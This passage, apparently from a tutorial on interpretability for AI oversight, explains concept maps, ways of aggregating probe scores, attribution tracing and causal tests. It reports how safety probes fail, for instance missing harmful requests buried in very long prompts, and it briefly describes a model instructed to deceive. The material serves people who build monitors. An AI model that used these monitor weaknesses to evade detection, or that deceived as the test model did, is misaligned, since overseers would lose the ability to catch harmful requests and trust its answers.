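If one of ten tokens scores 2, another scores 1 and the other eight score 0, then with *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5 the scores after one step are about 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two scores grows from 1 to 1.39, and the gap between the second score and the lowest grows from 1 to 1.27. Repeating this over several layers moves the highest scores further from the rest. With many more layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores would fade, but real models have too few layers for this to happen.

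Experiments support this account. Goldberg and colleagues found at least one such head for every concept in every model they examined, with a median of six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads narrowed the gap between the top 5% of tokens and the middling ones more than removing random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why some tokens start out ahead. According to the formula, a token reaches a very high score partly by collecting the concept from other tokens, so the strongest reading on a map may depend heavily on other words.

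To test whether the top scores are reliable, Goldberg and colleagues used them to detect whether a concept was present anywhere in an input. They answered yes if the highest-scoring token exceeded a threshold tuned for each concept on separate examples. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open Meta model. The first three datasets are pictures and the others are texts, including student essays with labelled parts of an argument (PERSUADE) and passages labelled by emotion (GoEmotions). "Summary" means a single activation that represents the whole input, and "Asking" means asking the model in words whether the concept is present.

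| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Summary | Asking | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

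Using only the highest-scoring token worked best on every dataset, by up to 14 points. The maximum would also work well if most of the concept's tokens stood out, so Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold to test whether the reliable evidence is confined to a few tokens. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the labelled tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold caught more of the concept's tokens but also let in too many unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoder features, however, worked about equally well over a wide range of thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this may be because the autoencoder's training already suppresses weak activity.

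This complicates the scores from the previous section. According to a plain-language summary of the work on the DebugML website, fewer than one in five of a concept's tokens are SuperActivators in most inputs. For the horse whose mask has 20 patches, that means at most three patches fire. If all three lie on the horse, the precision is 1, but the recall is only 3/20 = 0.15 and the F1 is 0.26. An overseer who uses a strict threshold should therefore judge the map by its precision, or by whether it hits the marked evidence at all. A lower threshold would raise the recall, but many of the extra patches would be noise.

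Goldberg and colleagues also used the strongest tokens, the SuperActivators, to draw better maps. Standard attribution methods can estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the activations' alignment with a target, usually the concept vector. Some hide parts of the input and measure how the alignment changes, and others calculate how sensitive the alignment is to each part. Goldberg and colleagues replaced the concept vector with the average activation of the SuperActivators in that input. In one kitchen photograph, the usual map for "person" spread over jars and pans, whereas the new one concentrated on the person.

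The next table gives each map's F1 against human annotations for the same Llama model on photographs (COCO) and student essays (PERSUADE). The first row uses no attribution method and scores each token by its own alignment with the target. When the target is the concept vector, this produces the ordinary concept map.

| Method | COCO, concept vector | COCO, local target | PERSUADE, concept vector | PERSUADE, local target |
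|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| CALM | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MFABA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

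The local target matched or beat the concept vector for all nine attribution methods on both datasets, though most of the gains were small, and several on the essays were within the margin of error. Raw scores did much worse with the local target. On COCO, the ordinary concept map agreed with the annotations better than any attribution map did with either target. But on OpenSurfaces, raw scores reached only 0.31, while LIME with the local target reached 0.68. A more elaborate map isn't necessarily more accurate, so an overseer should try both kinds on examples where the answer is known.

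The new maps also did better on insertion and deletion. For example, with LIME on COCO, the insertion score rose from 0.397 to 0.438 and the deletion score fell from 0.007 to 0.005. Both scores again measure alignment with the target, not the model's decision, so a model that represents the person perfectly but bases its answer on the jars would get the same scores.

### One alarm from many scores

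An overseer with thousands of messages can't look at every map, and needs a rule that turns the scores of all the tokens into one number and raises an alarm when that number is high. The same choice arises with probes for false statements or for any other property. With *n* tokens and scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the main options are:

- **Mean:** (*s*₁ + … + *sₙ*)/*n*.
- **Last token:** *sₙ*, on the theory that the last activation of a language model can draw on everything before it.
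- **Maximum:** the largest single score.
- **Rolling mean:** average the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens, and take the largest average.
- **Attention:** a weighted average Σⱼ *aⱼ* *sⱼ*, where the weight *aⱼ* is proportional to e^(*q*·*zⱼ*) and training finds the vector *q* along with *v*.

The maximum was clearly the best rule in Goldberg and colleagues' tests, but McKenzie and colleagues got a different result with high-stakes conversations. Their best rules were attention, the mean, and an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. Using the last token consistently worked badly. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best rules only on one set of doctor–patient material, where specific words may determine whether a conversation is high-stakes.

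This is probably because the two teams were looking for different kinds of concept. A dog appears in a particular part of a photograph, and one good patch is enough to show that it is there. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. A detector for the second kind of concept may be good at detecting that the concept is present but poorly suited to checking where, since there is no one place where it should fire.

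Under the attention rule, a token contributes its weight times its score, so a concept map showing only the scores doesn't fully explain the alarm. The map to inspect is that of the products *aⱼsⱼ*. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" had both high scores and high weights, and the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight went to milder words such as "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. Someone looking only at the scores would have expected an alarm.

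Long inputs make the choice of rule much more important. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, and they also chose the alarm thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of code. They made harmless long prompts by padding ordinary coding requests in a similar way, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

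| Rule | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, read with maximums | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

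The rules perform fairly similarly on short prompts, but the mean is useless on long ones because harmless text dilutes the attack. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt each score 9 points above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.001. Attention should in principle pick out the harmful part, but its small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up, and the probe had not learned to handle that many.

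Maximums have the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as the input gets longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 1,000 tokens will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. A prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens and nearly always raise one. Likewise, if the threshold for pictures is the 98th percentile of unrelated patches, about four patches in a picture of 196 will exceed it on average even when the concept is absent.

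Averaging scores within short windows and then taking the highest average dampens a stray token's score without diluting a sentence-length attack, which can fill a whole window. Kramár and colleagues chose this rule for their further experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Their better probes also pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. A token's score is then no longer the dot product of its activation with a single concept vector, but the scores can still be laid over the text.

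None of these detectors is reliable enough to act on by itself. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations were flagged, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried, which read the text itself, caught 55%. A flag is best used to select inputs for closer inspection, and the overseer should set the threshold using inputs about as long as those the detector will read.

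### The factory message

The overseer can now read the danger detector on "From: Plant Safety Office. The pump on line 3 is leaking acid." In this invented case, the threshold is 1.5 and four of the readings are:

| Place in the message | Danger score | Fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's name | 0.9 | No |
| "pump" | 0.2 | No |
| "leaking" | 1.6 | Yes |
| Final full stop | 2.6 | Yes |

Whether this message raises an alarm depends on the rule. The mean of the four readings is 1.325, below the threshold, but the maximum and the last token both give 2.6, well above it.

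The map appears to pass. The danger concept fires on "leaking", which is part of the marked evidence, "is leaking acid", and not on the sender's name or the pump. It also fires on the full stop, which is outside the marked words, but the overseer could reasonably excuse this because a language model may store a summary of the preceding text there. The same map would fail the pointing game, because its highest score is at the full stop. The overseer therefore has to decide in advance how to treat punctuation.

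The threshold also hides the score for the sender's name, which was 0.9. That is too low to fire but more than four times the score of "pump". We can't tell from the map whether the scores of 1.6 and 2.6 came from the leak or from the Safety Office.

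## Tracing where a concept fired back to what caused it

In the factory message, the danger concept scored 2.6 at the full stop. A full stop doesn't indicate danger by itself, so most of that score presumably came from earlier words, and only attention could have carried it there. To find out which words, we need to look at how attention moves a concept, because the most obvious ways of tracing it back can give the wrong answer.

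### How attention carries a concept to another token

When an attention head updates token *j*, it gives each token *i* a weight *Aⱼᵢ*. It multiplies the activation *zᵢ* by a matrix *W*, which training has fixed, and adds the result to token *j*'s activation in proportion to the weight. If *v* is the concept vector, the head therefore changes the score at *j* by

Δ*sⱼ* = Σᵢ *Aⱼᵢ* (*v* · *W* *zᵢ*).

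Each term in the sum is one token's contribution. Suppose a head at the full stop puts a weight of 0.5 on "Safety", 0.2 on "leaking" and 0.3 on words that contribute nothing. If *v* · *W* *z* is 3 for "Safety" and 2 for "leaking", the danger score at the full stop rises by 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9, and 1.5 of that comes from the sender.

The contribution depends on *v* · *W* *zᵢ*, which can be very different from the source's own danger score, *v* · *zᵢ*, because the matrix *W* can turn one direction into another. An activation that represents a safety department may therefore score low for danger and still raise the danger score of a later word, so an overseer can't find the source by looking for the highest score earlier in the message.

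They also can't rely on the attention weights at the full stop. If the sender's name had already affected "leaking" in an earlier layer, those weights would point to "leaking" instead of the name. In an ordinary language model, the source must be at or before the token where the concept fired, so the score at "leaking" can't depend on the later word "acid". In most image transformers, information moves in every direction, so any patch could be the source.

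### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) were the first to state the problem clearly for text, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They found a direction that separates positive from negative words, then had Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, classify one-sentence film reviews. They kept only the correctly classified reviews that contained a comma, so the model's accuracy started at 100%.

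Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, although a comma expresses no sentiment. Removing random directions from all tokens changed the results by less than 1%.

The share of the effect that passes through commas depends on the measure. Tigges and colleagues also tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Removing sentiment everywhere shrank this gap by 71%, while removing it only at commas shrank it by 18%, about a quarter of the full effect. Many reviews may have been close calls, where a modest loss was enough to change the answer. Even a quarter is a large share for commas, especially since the researchers did not select reviews whose commas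 followed an emotional phrase.

A second experiment compared the commas with the phrases before them. The model read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues swapped in information from a story with the preferences reversed, while holding the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Swapping the phrases but not their commas reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%.

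The punctuation mattered more when the preferences were farther from the rest of the story. In versions of the stories with full stops after the preferences, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when nothing came in between, and 1.15 times when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference. The models were small and the stories artificial, but the trend suggests that long documents need particular care.

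Even when a concept fires on a sensible word, the concept's score there may depend on other words. For example, in "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scored as negative in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and as positive by the tenth. Tigges and colleagues tried 27 such negations, and the score changed sign in 78% to 100% of them, depending on how they found the sentiment direction.

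Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the activations of nearly all tokens to zero in GPT-2's later layers, keeping only full stops and question marks, and the model still answered questions well. When the paper instead zeroed only those marks, performance collapsed. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at only three layers, and it was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from the text consistently lowered scores on tests of knowledge and long-text reading. This is weaker evidence that models store information in those tokens, because deleting "not" or a comma can also change what a sentence means. An overseer should therefore test how much the audited model relies on punctuation before deciding whether to excuse a concept that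 fires there.

### Background patches that describe the whole picture

Something similar happens in image transformers. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that about 2% of patches in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, had activations with roughly ten times the norm (length) of the rest. These patches mostly lay in uniform background, where neighbouring patches look alike and the model loses little information by overwriting one of them.

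The high-norm patches held less information than ordinary patches about their own part of the picture, but much more about the picture as a whole. A simple classifier could identify the exact position of 41.7% of the ordinary patches but only 22.8% of the high-norm ones. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a classifier given one ordinary patch identified the aircraft correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 79.1% for one high-norm patch. A concept detector for "airliner" could therefore fire on a patch of empty sky because that patch holds information about the whole picture.

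The norm creates another problem for concept maps. If two activations point in the same direction and one is ten times as long, its concept score is ten times as high. A background patch with a large norm could therefore score higher than the object, even if it only weakly resembles the concept. In the horse photograph, 2% of the 196 patches is about four, which is enough to fail the pointing game.

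Darcet and colleagues fixed this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The models stored information in the registers, and the high-norm patches disappeared. In a test of finding objects without labels, registers raised DINOv2's success rate from 35.3% to 55.4%.

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) also found them in small versions of other models, including OpenCLIP, an open model trained to match pictures with captions. The original DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models did not have them. Some patches in the large DINOv2 model attracted unusually strong attention without having a high norm, so an overseer who filters patches by norm alone will miss them.

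The patches don't always store the same information, either. In one version of PVT, a transformer that reduces the picture's resolution in stages, the high-norm patches revealed their exact position 100% of the time and were worse than ordinary patches for classifying the picture. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the role of high-norm patches depends on the model's architecture.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high norms in a version of OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. Copying these neurons' activity to other positions could make high-norm patches appear anywhere, even in the shape of a heart. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) looks for an earlier cause in the extra token that many image transformers use to summarise the picture.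 In the large DINOv2 model, the patches that would develop high norms gave up to 40% of their attention to this summary token at layer 15, about two layers before their norms rose sharply.

When Ma and colleagues blocked patches from reading the summary token, the average norm of the affected patches fell by 76.3%, from 523 to 124, while that of other background patches fell only from 54 to 49. This is good evidence that reading the summary token is a major cause of the high norms, though probably not the only one, because the affected patches still had more than twice the usual norm. The two accounts are compatible, because attention may bring in the global information and a few neurons may then greatly amplify it.

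Both teams offer repairs that avoid training a model from scratch. Jiang and colleagues add a blank token and move the neurons' activity to it. Switching the neurons off reduced OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20%, so the model evidently depends on the information they store. Ma and colleagues block attention to the summary token, adjust some of the weights using 500 pictures, or fine-tune the model. For OpenCLIP on one set of photographs, these repairs raised the overlap between predicted and true object regions from 33.4% to 40.5%, 43.0% and 45.1% respectively.

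A cleaner map doesn't necessarily make an audit more reliable. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that registers reduce high norms, but that high norms are not the root cause of irrelevant background patches getting high scores. Any repair also changes the model, so if the deployed version stores its horse concept in patches of sky, a map from a repaired version describes a different computation. The overseer can use the repaired map to look for possible sources, but should test them in the original model.

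### Tracing a score with gradients

The cheapest way to look for a source is to ask how sensitive the score is to each input token. The overseer chooses a layer, a concept vector and the position *j* where the concept fired. If *xᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents token *i* when it enters the model, the method called gradient times input gives that token the credit

*cᵢ* = *xᵢ* · ∂*sⱼ*/∂*xᵢ*.

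The gradient, ∂*sⱼ*/∂*xᵢ*, measures how fast the score changes as each number in *xᵢ* changes. The output is one positive or negative number per token, and the calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Its main weakness is that it measures the slope only at the actual input. For example, the danger score might rise by 2 as some quantity in the sender's name goes from 0 to 1, then stay level. If the actual value is 2, the slope there is zero, so the method attributes none of the score to the name, even though the name raised it by 2.

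Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*sⱼ*/∂*xᵢ* evaluated at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′) d*α*.

In the example, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 1. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the sender the full 2 points. Apart from errors in approximating the integral, the credits add up to the difference between the score on the actual input and the score on the baseline. If the full stop scores 2.6 in the real message and 0.4 in a harmless baseline message, the credits should total 2.2 points.

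Computing the integral usually takes dozens of forward and backward passes, and the result depends on the baseline. A blank input is a common choice, but the model may never have seen one. The points along the path are also mixtures of words that don't correspond to any real text. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an odd result, though for a predicted word rather than a concept. When a model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", integrated gradients gave "capital" 84% of the credit and "France" none.

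### Splitting the score during a forward pass

Hong and colleagues keep a running account of where each activation came from. Their method, a decomposed forward pass, works as follows:

1. At the start, each token's activation belongs entirely to that token.
2. In each attention layer, the method moves these shares between positions using the weights from the model's normal run.
3. In the rest of each layer, it divides each neuron's output among the shares that contributed to its input.
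4. At the chosen layer, it takes the dot product of the concept vector with each share.

If *zⱼₘ* is the part of the activation at position *j* that came from token *m*, then

*sⱼ* = Σₘ *v* · *zⱼₘ*.

The output gives each input token's contribution to the concept score, and the contributions add up exactly to that score. Unlike the attention weights of a single layer, they include a token's indirect effects through other tokens.

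Knowing what caused a concept to fire is often more useful than knowing where it fired, as an experiment by Hong and colleagues shows. They gave models a question and a false statement that suggested a wrong answer, and used a probe to find tokens whose activations looked untruthful. They then removed either those tokens or an equal number of tokens that had contributed most to the untruthful readings. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

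| Input | CounterFact | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60.6% | 83.6% |
| With the false statement | 3.3% | 70.3% |
| After removing tokens where the probe fired | 16.0% | 71.5% |
| After removing the sources | 59.2% | 76.6% |

On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, removing the sources undid nearly all the damage. In 10 of 12 comparisons across six models and two datasets, removing the sources did better than removing the tokens where the probe fired. The exceptions were two Qwen models on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

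The method needs only one forward pass, but it takes a lot of memory. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 activations per layer, and splitting each by source produces up to a million shares. Hong and colleagues process the shares in groups when they don't fit in memory, which takes longer.

A neuron responds to its combined input, so there is no single correct way to divide its output among the parts of that input. Hong and colleagues give each part credit in proportion to e^*a*, where *a* is the amount that part adds to the neuron's input. Even a part that adds nothing gets some credit, since e⁰ = 1. They chose this rule because it worked in tests. Hiding the 10% of tokens with the most credit for an answer changed the model's probability for that answer by 80.8%, compared with 59.4% under a simpler proportional rule.

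A more serious limitation is that the method takes the attention weights as given, so it traces what attention copied but not what set the weights. If the sender's name made the full stop attend more to "leaking", the method would attribute the extra danger to the leak, and the overseer would underestimate the sender's influence.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also divides a probe's decision among the source tokens, but warns that the result explains the probe, not the model's own computation. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the parts of a network that drove only the probe's score hardly changed the model's output, which is a reason to take this warning seriously.

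### Tracing a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder feature also needs tracing, because its label describes the kind of text it tends to be active on, not what activated it in a particular case. Hong and colleagues applied the decomposed forward pass to features from Llama-3.1-8B. One feature, labelled as relating to climate change, had an activation of 7.47 at "environmental" in a passage about city planning. The word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributed 9.44. This exceeds the total because other contributions were negative, including −0.66 from "environmental" itself.

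In a sentence that called avocado toast "a simple yet trendy breakfast option", a feature for simplicity was active at a comma, but the largest contribution to its activation came from the word "simple". Hong and colleagues picked individual examples like this one to illustrate the method, so the examples don't establish how often a feature's source is somewhere other than the token where it fired.

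Gradients can trace features too. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, studied language models that classify patients with Alzheimer's disease. They start with an importance *ψᵢ* for each feature *aᵢ* and carry it back to each number *xₖ* in the input:

Φₖ = Σᵢ *ψᵢ* ∂*aᵢ*/∂*xₖ*.

An overseer interested in one feature can set that feature's importance to 1 and all the others to 0. Once an autoencoder for the right layer exists, the calculation takes about as long as any other gradient, but training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute. The overseer also can't use this method to find out why a feature failed to fire, because an inactive feature normally stays inactive under a tiny change to the input, so its gradient is zero.

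Mamalakis and colleagues note that attribution methods often disagree. They run six methods and train another model to produce a single explanation, partly by rewarding similarity to a weighted average of the six. This makes the explanations more consistent, but the six methods can share a mistake. When methods disagree, an overseer can often learn more by editing the input.

### Replacing a span and measuring again

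In replacement, the overseer writes a second version of the input that differs in one span, runs the model on both versions, and compares the concept scores at the same position. The difference is the edit's total effect on the score through every route in the model, including changes in where the model attends. The method needs no theory of how to divide credit among parts of the input, and it requires only enough access to read the score.

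Each version takes one run. Testing ten spans separately takes ten runs in addition to the original, and testing every pair takes another 45. For long documents, it makes sense to use gradients or a decomposed forward pass to pick a few likely sources, then confirm them by replacement.

There are three common ways to get a misleading result:

- **The replacement has a meaning of its own.** Replacing "is leaking acid" with "is on fire" would raise the danger score and make the leak look harmless. The overseer should try several replacements and see whether they agree.
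- **The edit moves other tokens.** A shorter sender's name shifts every later word, and position can affect an activation. Tigges and colleagues paired film reviews with the same number of tokens for this reason.
- **Another span supplies the same information.** If a message reports the leak twice, replacing either report alone may barely change the score. The overseer has to replace both.

### Why pictures are harder

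Parts of a picture can also be replaced, but swapping a horse for something equally natural is much harder than swapping a phrase. The other methods have difficulties too. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) shows which concepts an image classifier used and where they were in the picture when the classifier is a convolutional network, in which each position in a layer draws mainly on one area of the picture. For vision transformers, it produces concept vectors and ranks the concepts by how much they mattered for a class, but it doesn't map where they were.

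One reason they give is that attention can mix information from the whole picture, and its weights don't reliably indicate which parts are important. If a bird's yellow beak and black eye lie in neighbouring patches, existing methods can't cleanly separate the credit for "yellow beak" from that for "black eye". Patches are also coarse. A standard patch is 16 × 16 pixels, and a small beak may be split between several of them. Methods that divide the credit into parts that add up must also simplify attention, because attention doesn't work by simple addition.

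Concept maps for vision transformers can still be useful. Goldberg and colleagues' maps of the COCO photographs matched human annotations fairly well, and Darcet and colleagues found that ordinary patches retain a good deal of information about their position. But a map can match the annotations on average and still give the wrong source for a particular patch.

Choosing the right layer helps somewhat. Elisha and colleagues measured how closely their concept vectors aligned with new examples of the same concepts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one 12-layer vision transformer, the alignment was 0.49 at the first layer, 0.54 at the sixth and 0.40 at the last. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, it was 0.68. An overseer of a vision transformer should therefore try the middle layers first, and treat the patches where the concept fires as places to start editing the picture.

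### The source of the danger score

The factory message is short enough to test by replacement. The overseer changes "Plant Safety Office" to "Plant Catering Office" and "is leaking acid" to "is running well", first separately and then together. Both edits keep the number of words the same. These are the invented readings at the full stop, where the threshold is still 1.5:

| Sender | Condition of the pump | Danger score | Fires? |
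|---|---|---|---|
| Plant Safety Office | is leaking acid | 2.6 | Yes |
| Plant Catering Office | is leaking acid | 1.0 | No |
| Plant Safety Office | is running well | 2.0 | Yes |
| Plant Catering Office | is running well | 0.4 | No |

Changing the sender lowers the score by 1.6, while removing the leak lowers it by only 0.6, so most of the danger signal came from the sender. The danger concept fires when the Safety Office reports that the pump is running well, but not when the Catering Office reports an acid leak.

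The last row shows that the two effects are additive, since each edit lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the overseer has made the other. If that row had scored 1.0, the leak would have raised the score only when the Safety Office reported it, and there would have been no single correct way to divide the credit between the two.

The overseer should repeat the test with other harmless senders, in case "Catering" lowers the danger score for some reason other than being harmless. They should also change only the sender and remeasure the score at "leaking", which was 1.6. If it falls below the threshold there too, then even the score that seemed to show the model relied on the right evidence depended on who sent the message.

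## Testing whether the decision used the concept

In the factory message, most of the danger score at the full stop came from the sender. That matters only if the model's label depends on the danger score. A concept can be readable at a position without affecting the answer, because later layers may use a different direction in the activation there, or not use that activation at all. For example, a language model predicts the next word using only the last layer's output at the final token, so a concept that fires on an earlier word in that output cannot affect the prediction.

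*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked language models whether one thing causes another, then asked the same question the other way round. A probe could read the causal direction from the models' activations, but the models' yes-or-no answers didn't express it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the network's activations, but removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random ones.

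### Measuring sensitivity

The weakest test measures how the output would respond to slightly more of the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Let *z* be an input's activation at some layer, *v* the concept vector scaled to length 1, and *h* the score that the rest of the model gives to a class. The concept sensitivity is the directional derivative

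*S* = lim(*ε*→0) [*h*(*z* + *εv*) − *h*(*z*)] / *ε* = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which *S* is positive. If adding more "striped" would raise the zebra score in 180 of 200 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a random set of pictures produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different random examples and check whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. They found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras in widely used image classifiers.

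A positive derivative doesn't show that the concept contributed to this answer, because a model can be sensitive to danger in a message that contains none. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a high derivative doesn't measure how large a role the direction played. The TCAV score ignores the size of the derivative, so a concept that would raise the class score by a tiny amount in every picture gets the maximum score of 1. Like gradient times input, the derivative also misses a concept whose effect has levelled off. The result may also depend on the layer, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that vectors for the same concept in different layers may not have the same effect.

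The original TCAV also gives no location. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, calculate a separate value for each token or patch:

*Sᵢ* = *aᵢ* (*gᵢ* · *v*),

where *gᵢ* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation at patch *i*. The weight *aᵢ* is the attention that the model's summary token pays to that patch, averaged over the attention heads. Many image classifiers base their answer on this token.

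Eggen and colleagues added the weight because of a pattern they saw in a vision transformer. In early layers, concept sensitivity varied a lot between patches, while the summary token attended to them almost equally. In deeper layers, the summary token attended more selectively, while sensitivity evened out, perhaps because attention had spread the concept across patches. Multiplying sensitivity by attention keeps some contrast between patches at every depth.

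In most cases, the concept that best suited the class came to dominate in the deeper layers. The maps were less consistent. At the same layer, the spots on one dalmatian had positive values for "dotted", while some spots on another had negative values. The attention weighting is also questionable, because the gradient already includes every route from a patch to the class score. Multiplying by attention underweights a patch whose information reaches the summary token through other patches. Eggen and colleagues don't regard either version of TCAV as a definitive measure of concept sensitivity. The per-token map is most useful to an overseer for choosing where to intervene.

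### Removing the concept at one position

A stronger test removes the concept from the activation and lets the model finish its calculation. With *v* again of length 1, the new activation is

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *v*) *v*.

If *z* = (2.5, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the concept score is 2.5, and removing the component along *v* leaves an activation of (0, 4). If this removal changes the answer much more than removing random directions does, the model was relying on something along *v* at that position. The conclusion is much less certain if the answer stays the same.

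*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with a simple example. Suppose a model stores a fact *y* twice, as the activation (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a newly trained probe can read *y* from the second copy. If the rest of the model uses the second copy, the answer doesn't change, and the overseer wrongly concludes that the model didn't use *y*. If it uses the first copy, the answer changes even though the activation still contains *y*.

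Jiang removed a probe's direction in small models trained to track the state of a sequence, such as how deeply a series of brackets is nested. In every case checked, a probe retrained after the removal recovered the original probe's accuracy. On the bracket task, one transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, but a retrained probe still read the depth perfectly.

A stronger test keeps training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then removes all of those directions from the running model. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy under this test, after allowing for chance, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions was removed. One of them had lost only 0.02% when Jiang removed a single direction. Retraining a probe takes little compute, and an overseer should do it before treating an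 unchanged answer as evidence that the model didn't use the concept. This check can still miss a concept that the model also stores in a form no linear probe can read.

Later layers can also restore what an overseer removes, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a language model. The direction was associated with a divergent way of responding that the paper calls derailing. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour, so an overseer should measure changes in the decision rather than in the wording.

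The effects of removing different features can also cancel. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the sparse autoencoder features that their truth probe shared with the model, the share of flipped answers rose until they had removed about 96 features, then fell because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. An overseer who removed only the largest set would have underestimated how much the model depended on the higher-ranked features.

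The direction of the flips matters as well. In one test, a model was instructed to deceive when judging 800 statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy didn't improve. The features supported the answer "True", so removing them changed the model's answers without making it honest.

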